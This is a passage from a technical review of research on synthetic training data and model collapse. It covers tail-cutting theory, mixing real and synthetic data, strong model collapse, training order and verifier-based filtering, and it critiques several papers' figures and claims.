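The results conflict. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that Pleias's 600-million-parameter model, trained on SYNTH, beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions. In Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, SYNTH scored 10.0, slightly below Cosmopedia. The Pleias model trained on several times as many tokens as the models in that comparison, and SYNTH contains the question-and-answer format of many tests, which may explain part of the difference.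 Even in Pleias's own tests, the model lagged on benchmarks that reward broad web knowledge, which Pleias attributes to SYNTH's limited set of sources.

A more controlled study appeared in July 2026. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, took about 1,800 mathematics and 2,000 physics questions and had a teacher model write up to 32 correct solutions to each. They then fine-tuned smaller student models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions per question. Their theory closely resembles the lookup model, with skills as the items and solutions as the samples. With a power-law tail of rare skills, accuracy after r solutions per question approaches a ceiling P∞ as

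P(r) ≈ P∞ − A × r^(-α)

Here A and α are constants, and the ceiling depends on the questions and the teacher. The experiments show diminishing returns but no clear ceiling. With the stronger teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1, one student's accuracy in mathematics still rose from 39.8% to 42.4% when the number of solutions increased from 16 to 32. With a weaker teacher, another student's accuracy levelled off at about 34%.

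The formula's forecasts do little to show whether accuracy has a ceiling. When fitted on up to 16 solutions, the formula predicted accuracy at 32 solutions with an average error of 0.45 percentage points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, was off by 0.54 points.

The comparison between more solutions and more questions is clearer. Guo and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed and compared using all the questions with a few solutions each to using a quarter of the questions with four times as many solutions each. In mathematics, the two did about equally well when the total was small, but using all the questions did better when it was large. In physics, using all the questions did better at every total. More questions also did better in a test with a much larger pool of mixed science questions, and the advantage grew with the size of the dataset.

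New questions that the teacher wrote itself from the existing ones did not help. For the same total number of examples, they were worse than extra solutions to the original questions. The study covers only fine-tuning in technical subjects, and a judge model removed most wrong answers, so it provides little evidence about a generator with errors like those in the GCD task.

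## Does adding real data restore the scaling law?

In the lookup model, adding real data restores the scaling law. Any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually ends the plateau, because the real samples keep supplying items the generator lost. "A Tale of Tails" proves this in Theorem 3.2 and reports experiments that mix real and synthetic data, using GCDs and Llama-2. Later the same year, three of its five authors proved almost the opposite for data with wrong labels.

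### Why the plateau ends

Suppose a fraction π of the T training samples is real, and the rest comes from a generator that covers only the k most common items. Those common items appear in both kinds of data, so the model learns them about as fast as it would from real data alone. An item beyond rank k appears only in the real data. If its probability is p, it is absent from the whole dataset with probability (1 − πp)^T. The model therefore learns these rare items only as well as it would from πT real samples.

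The likeliest of the missing items has a probability of order k^(-β), so it turns up once πT reaches about k^β. The plateau therefore ends near

T ≈ k^β/π

By then the table holds all the common items, and the remaining error is that of a model trained on πT real samples:

E(T) ≍ (πT)^(-c)

The exponent c is the original one, so the scaling law is back. The cost is a constant factor of π^(-c).

In the running example (β = 3/2, k = 1,000), the plateau starts near 31,600 samples. With 10% real data, recovery starts near 316,000 samples, and the error settles at about 2.15 times that of all-real data. With 1% real data, recovery starts near 3.2 million samples, and the error settles at 4.6 times that of all-real data.

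The paper calls this delayed recovery "grokking". Researchers usually use that word for a network that has memorised a fixed dataset and, after much more training on it, suddenly starts to do well on new examples. Here the dataset grows, and the recovery comes from the new information in it.

If the generator narrows the tail instead of cutting it off, the error falls more slowly but doesn't plateau. An appendix to the paper gives the error from mixing real data with this synthetic data as the sum of a fast-falling term from the real data and a slow-falling term from the synthetic data. That can't be right, because the slow term would dominate at large sample sizes, whereas under the theorem the original rate returns. The error should follow the smaller of the two terms. With 10% real data and a generator temperature of 0.9, the original rate would return only after billions of samples.

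### When synthetic data help

Corollary 3.3 concerns the opposite situation, in which someone has a little real data and adds synthetic data to it. As long as the number of real samples is well below k^β, the error depends on the total:

E ≍ (T_real + T_synthetic)^(-c) + k^(-(β − 1))

The table shows the effect in the running example. Its figures are calculated from the formulas, with constants included, and do not appear in the paper.

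| Real samples | Error with real data alone | Error after adding 1 million synthetic samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 1 million | 0.94% | 0.94% |

Someone with 1,000 real samples gains a lot, since reaching 2.4% with real data alone would take about 60,000 samples, while someone with a million is no better or worse off. The corollary can't explain why Kang and colleagues' mixtures with rephrased text did better than the same amount of web text, because in the lookup model a synthetic sample is at best slightly better than a real one.

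### Buying only the rare data

If synthetic data is missing only the rare items, one option is to buy real data that contains only rare items. Theorem 3.1 covers a dataset that is half synthetic, with items only up to a cutoff rank k, and half real, with items only from rank N upwards. If N is right at k, the scaling law returns. If N is larger than k by a constant factor, the items between the two ranks appear in neither half, so a plateau remains, and the paper calls such a purchase "worthless".

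Real data that starts at a rank N well above k still lowers the plateau, as the paper's own proof shows. It reduces the missing share of real data from k^(-(β − 1)) to k^(-(β − 1)) − N^(-(β − 1)). For β = 3/2, starting at N = 2k removes about 71% of the missing share, which in the example lowers the plateau from 2.4% to 0.7%. Matching that with ordinary real data would take about 2.3 million samples. Even starting at N = 10k removes almost a third. The theorem is correct in a notation that ignores constant factors, but those factors matter to someone buying data.

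The same notation obscures how valuable targeted real data would be. Items beyond rank 1,000 make up 2.4% of real data, so one sample drawn only from them covers the tail as well as 41 ordinary samples. A similar calculation gives an error of 0.34% for half a million such samples combined with half a million synthetic ones, compared with 0.94% for a million ordinary real samples. Targeting the data this way requires knowing which items the generator lacks, and the theorem gives no method for finding them.

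### A test with missing image classes

In *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested how omitting rare items affects a neural network. They describe three phases: rapid learning up to about k^β samples, a plateau, and "tail learning" from about k^β/π samples. These two sample counts are the breakpoints in Theorem 3.2.

"A Tale of Tails" tested its predictions by training an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The class frequencies were set to follow a Zipf distribution with β = 2. Only 6.25% of the training data was real, and the synthetic part lacked the 30 rarest classes. The predicted breakpoints were thus 4,900 and 78,400 samples. The results broadly matched the predictions. The classifier first learned the common classes, then improved slowly, and later began to recognise the rare ones.

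The "synthetic" pictures were corrupted photographs, not the output of a model, and the researchers removed the rare classes by hand. They also tested on equal numbers of pictures from every class. If the test set had matched the class frequencies of the real data, the 30 rare classes would have made up only about 0.26% of it, and the recovery would have been almost invisible.

Wang and colleagues also generalise the lookup model by letting the chance of a correct answer fall with an item's rank. Their printed formula for the third phase includes a constant term as large as the plateau, which rules out the recovery the formula is meant to describe. This term should vanish when their parameters are set to match the lookup model.

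### Mixing in the GCD task

The GCD experiment is a harder test because the generator gives wrong answers where the theory assumes items are missing. Dohmatob and colleagues trained ten models for each mixture in three number bases. They counted a run as successful if the model learned a GCD that no model trained only on synthetic data had learned. Each cell below gives the number of successful runs, then, in millions of examples, when the model learned the new GCD and how long that was after it learned its previous one.

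| Synthetic share | Base 1000 | Base 2023 | Base 4913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 / 465 / 243 | 7 / 530 / 567 | 10 / 1,180 / 520 |
| 9% | 8 / 560 / 320 | 8 / 715 / 530 | 9 / 910 / 340 |
| 27% | 5 / 790 / 560 | 7 / 790 / 1,220 | 10 / 1,390 / 680 |
| 50% | 2 / 1,310 / 190 | 7 / 1,140 / 1,220 | 8 / 1,280 / 1,180 |
| 73% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper says the table "clearly demonstrates" that more synthetic data means a longer delay. This is mostly true, but in bases 2023 and 4913 the delay was shorter with 9% synthetic data than with none, and in base 1000 it dropped at 50%, where only two runs succeeded. Three of the delays for base 2023 are also longer than the total number of examples seen by then, which is impossible for any single run. For base 4913 with no synthetic data, the text reports nine successes and the table ten.

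No run succeeded with 73% synthetic data. "A Tale of Tails" attributes this to having to stop most runs at about 3 billion examples, probably before recovery began. By a rough estimate from the paper's theory, if a model needs a fixed amount of real data to learn a new GCD, it should take 3.7 times as long on a mixture with 27% real data as on real data alone. That comes to about 1.7 billion examples in base 1000, 2.0 billion in base 2023 and 4.4 billion in base 4913. So early stopping could explain the failures in base 4913, but it explains those in the other two bases less well.

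Wrong labels are another possible explanation. The generator makes consistent mistakes, so when 73% of the data is synthetic, 73% of the examples of any GCD the generator never learned have the same wrong answer. A model that learns the most common answer will get these examples wrong however much data it sees. This would also explain the sudden drop from 17 successes in 30 runs at 50% synthetic data to none at 73%. Longer runs at 73%, or runs at 60%, could distinguish the two explanations.

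### Mixing in language

For Llama-2, Dohmatob and colleagues mixed real Wikipedia endings into the generated ones, at 2% in one experiment and 10% in another. They report that even 2% reduced the damage significantly, and that both curves match the predicted plateau and recovery.

However, the theorem cannot fully apply to text, as the paper acknowledges, because it requires each item to have one correct answer. A language model learns the probabilities in its training data. If a fraction π of that data is real, its probabilities differ from the real ones by 1 − π times the gap between the synthetic and real probabilities. With 2% real data, 98% of the gap remains, no matter how large the dataset is. In the paper's bigram simulations with equal parts real and synthetic data, the sharp plateau and recovery became a gentle S-shaped curve. When the real data was capped at 10,000 samples and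 only the synthetic data grew, the error started to rise.

Still, it makes sense that 2% helped so much. Suppose top-p sampling removes the least likely 10% of the probability at every step. A model that perfectly learned this output would give the removed tokens zero probability, and its test loss would be infinite. With 2% real data, the model gives those tokens a fiftieth of their true probability, and its loss is only about 0.30 nats per token above the minimum (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 10% real data, the excess is about 0.14 nats. These figures are calculated for an idealised model, not measured in the experiment. They show how a little real data can greatly reduce the loss early on and still leave a permanent floor.

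### Strong model collapse

Such a floor is the subject of the later paper. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. The real and synthetic data have the same inputs, but the synthetic labels follow a different set of weights. With plenty of data, the fitted weights end up at the average of the two sets, so a synthetic share of p2 pulls them a fraction p2 of the way towards the wrong ones. Squaring this gives the floor:

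E ≈ σ² d/n + p2² c²

Here n is the number of samples, d the number of features, σ² the noise in the labels, and c² the average squared difference between the real and synthetic labels before noise. The first term shrinks as data are added but the second does not, so the error stops improving unless the synthetic share goes to zero.

The abstract of the version presented at ICLR in 2025 says that one synthetic sample in a thousand can be enough, where the first version said one in a hundred. That is true, but at one in a thousand the floor is only a millionth of the mismatch. If the mismatch is as large as the noise, the floor matters as much as ordinary estimation error only once there are about a million samples per feature. When half the data is synthetic, it does so at four samples per feature.

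Small networks trained on handwritten digits behaved as predicted, with scaling that slowed and then flattened as the synthetic share rose. The language experiment is less conclusive. The researchers trained GPT-2 models on children's stories mixed with another GPT-2 model's imitations. Moderate shares of imitations delayed progress, but the researchers only expected a plateau and did not observe one. Mixtral, also a language model, wrote the stories that served as real data.

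In the regression setting, giving synthetic samples less weight helps, but the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows. Repeatedly retraining on a mixture of real and synthetic data and regenerating the synthetic part restores the original scaling rate, but in experiments this did worse than training on the real part alone.

This result and Theorem 3.2 are compatible because they concern different faults. The lookup model's synthetic data omit rare items but label everything else correctly, so real samples can supply the missing items without conflicting with the synthetic ones. In the regression, the synthetic labels follow incorrect weights, so the model has to fit a compromise between them and the real labels. *Strong Model Collapse* defines synthetic data as any data that deviate from the real distribution. That definition is broader than its proof supports, because the floor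 disappears if the synthetic labels follow the correct weights.

In ordinary language modelling, data that leaves out a possible next word is both incomplete and misleading, because the omission raises the probabilities the model learns for all the other words.

### Training on real data last

The floor also depends on the order of the training data. Li and Zou (2026) analysed a model that adjusts its weights after each sample and sees every sample once, in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*. If real and synthetic samples arrive in random order, the error has the same floor, proportional to the square of the synthetic share. If all the synthetic samples come before the real ones, the error falls to zero as both sets grow, even with the same proportions.

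In the second case, the model trains on synthetic data first, which only sets the starting point for training on real data, and enough real data will correct any flaws in it. A good starting point can still reduce the amount of real data needed. Li and Zou prove that synthetic data help exactly when starting from the weights they produce leaves less error than starting from the original weights, given the same training on real data. Synthetic data do not reduce the error caused by noise in the real labels. The proof covers only linear regression, so it is a reason to test this order of training in language models, not evidence that it works there.

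### Checking synthetic data before use

Another approach is to remove the wrong labels. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to *A Tale of Tails* by the same five researchers, takes this approach. It starts from the observation that judging an answer is often easier than producing one.

A transformer trained on 200,000 examples to compute the five eigenvalues (characteristic numbers) of a 5 × 5 matrix got 20.2% right to within 1%. It often produced a good answer without ranking it first. When it generated 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was right in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was right in only 19.2%.

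New transformers trained on 10 million of the generator's unchecked answers did worse than the generator, despite having 50 times as much training data. Accuracy nearly doubled when a perfect verifier kept only answers within 1% of the truth. In a separate test with a tolerance of 2%, the generator scored 66.9%. New models trained on a million examples scored 60.5% with unchecked answers and 84.0% when a verifier chose the best of 50 candidates.

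The verifier doesn't have to be perfect. For a simple classifier with two classes and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that training succeeds if the generator's error rate is below

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

where φ is the chance that the verifier keeps a correct answer and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Above p*, the classifier learns the opposite of the truth. Without any checking p* is 1/2, which fits the wrong-label explanation for the GCD runs that failed at 73%. In the eigenvalue task, new models overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, when the verifier still let through about 54% of the wrong answers. The paper calls this close to the generator's error rate, but that was about 0.80, so the formula is only a rough guide outside its own setting.

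The second experiment used news summaries. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They scored summaries by how many words they shared with the professional ones. Models trained on a random selection of the generated summaries did worse than the fine-tuned Llama-2 when given the same amount of training data, and nearly matched it when given more. A model trained on the eighth of the generated summaries that best matched the professional ones beat even a model trained on all the professional summaries.

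That selection needs a professional summary for every article, so it doesn't reduce the need for real data. The verifiers that don't need those summaries gave mixed results. Training on the summaries to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability produced a model better than the generator. Selection by a fine-tuned Llama-3, which writes better summaries than Llama-2, worked about as well as random selection.

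Verifying synthetic data helps more when the data is misleading than when it is incomplete. In the lookup model, a verifier would find nothing to reject, and the items beyond the cutoff would still be missing. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that, in linear regression, the benefit also depends on the verifier's bias, how strictly it selects and the amount of synthetic data. In February 2026, *From Collapse to Improvement* still described such filtering methods as lacking a thorough evaluation.
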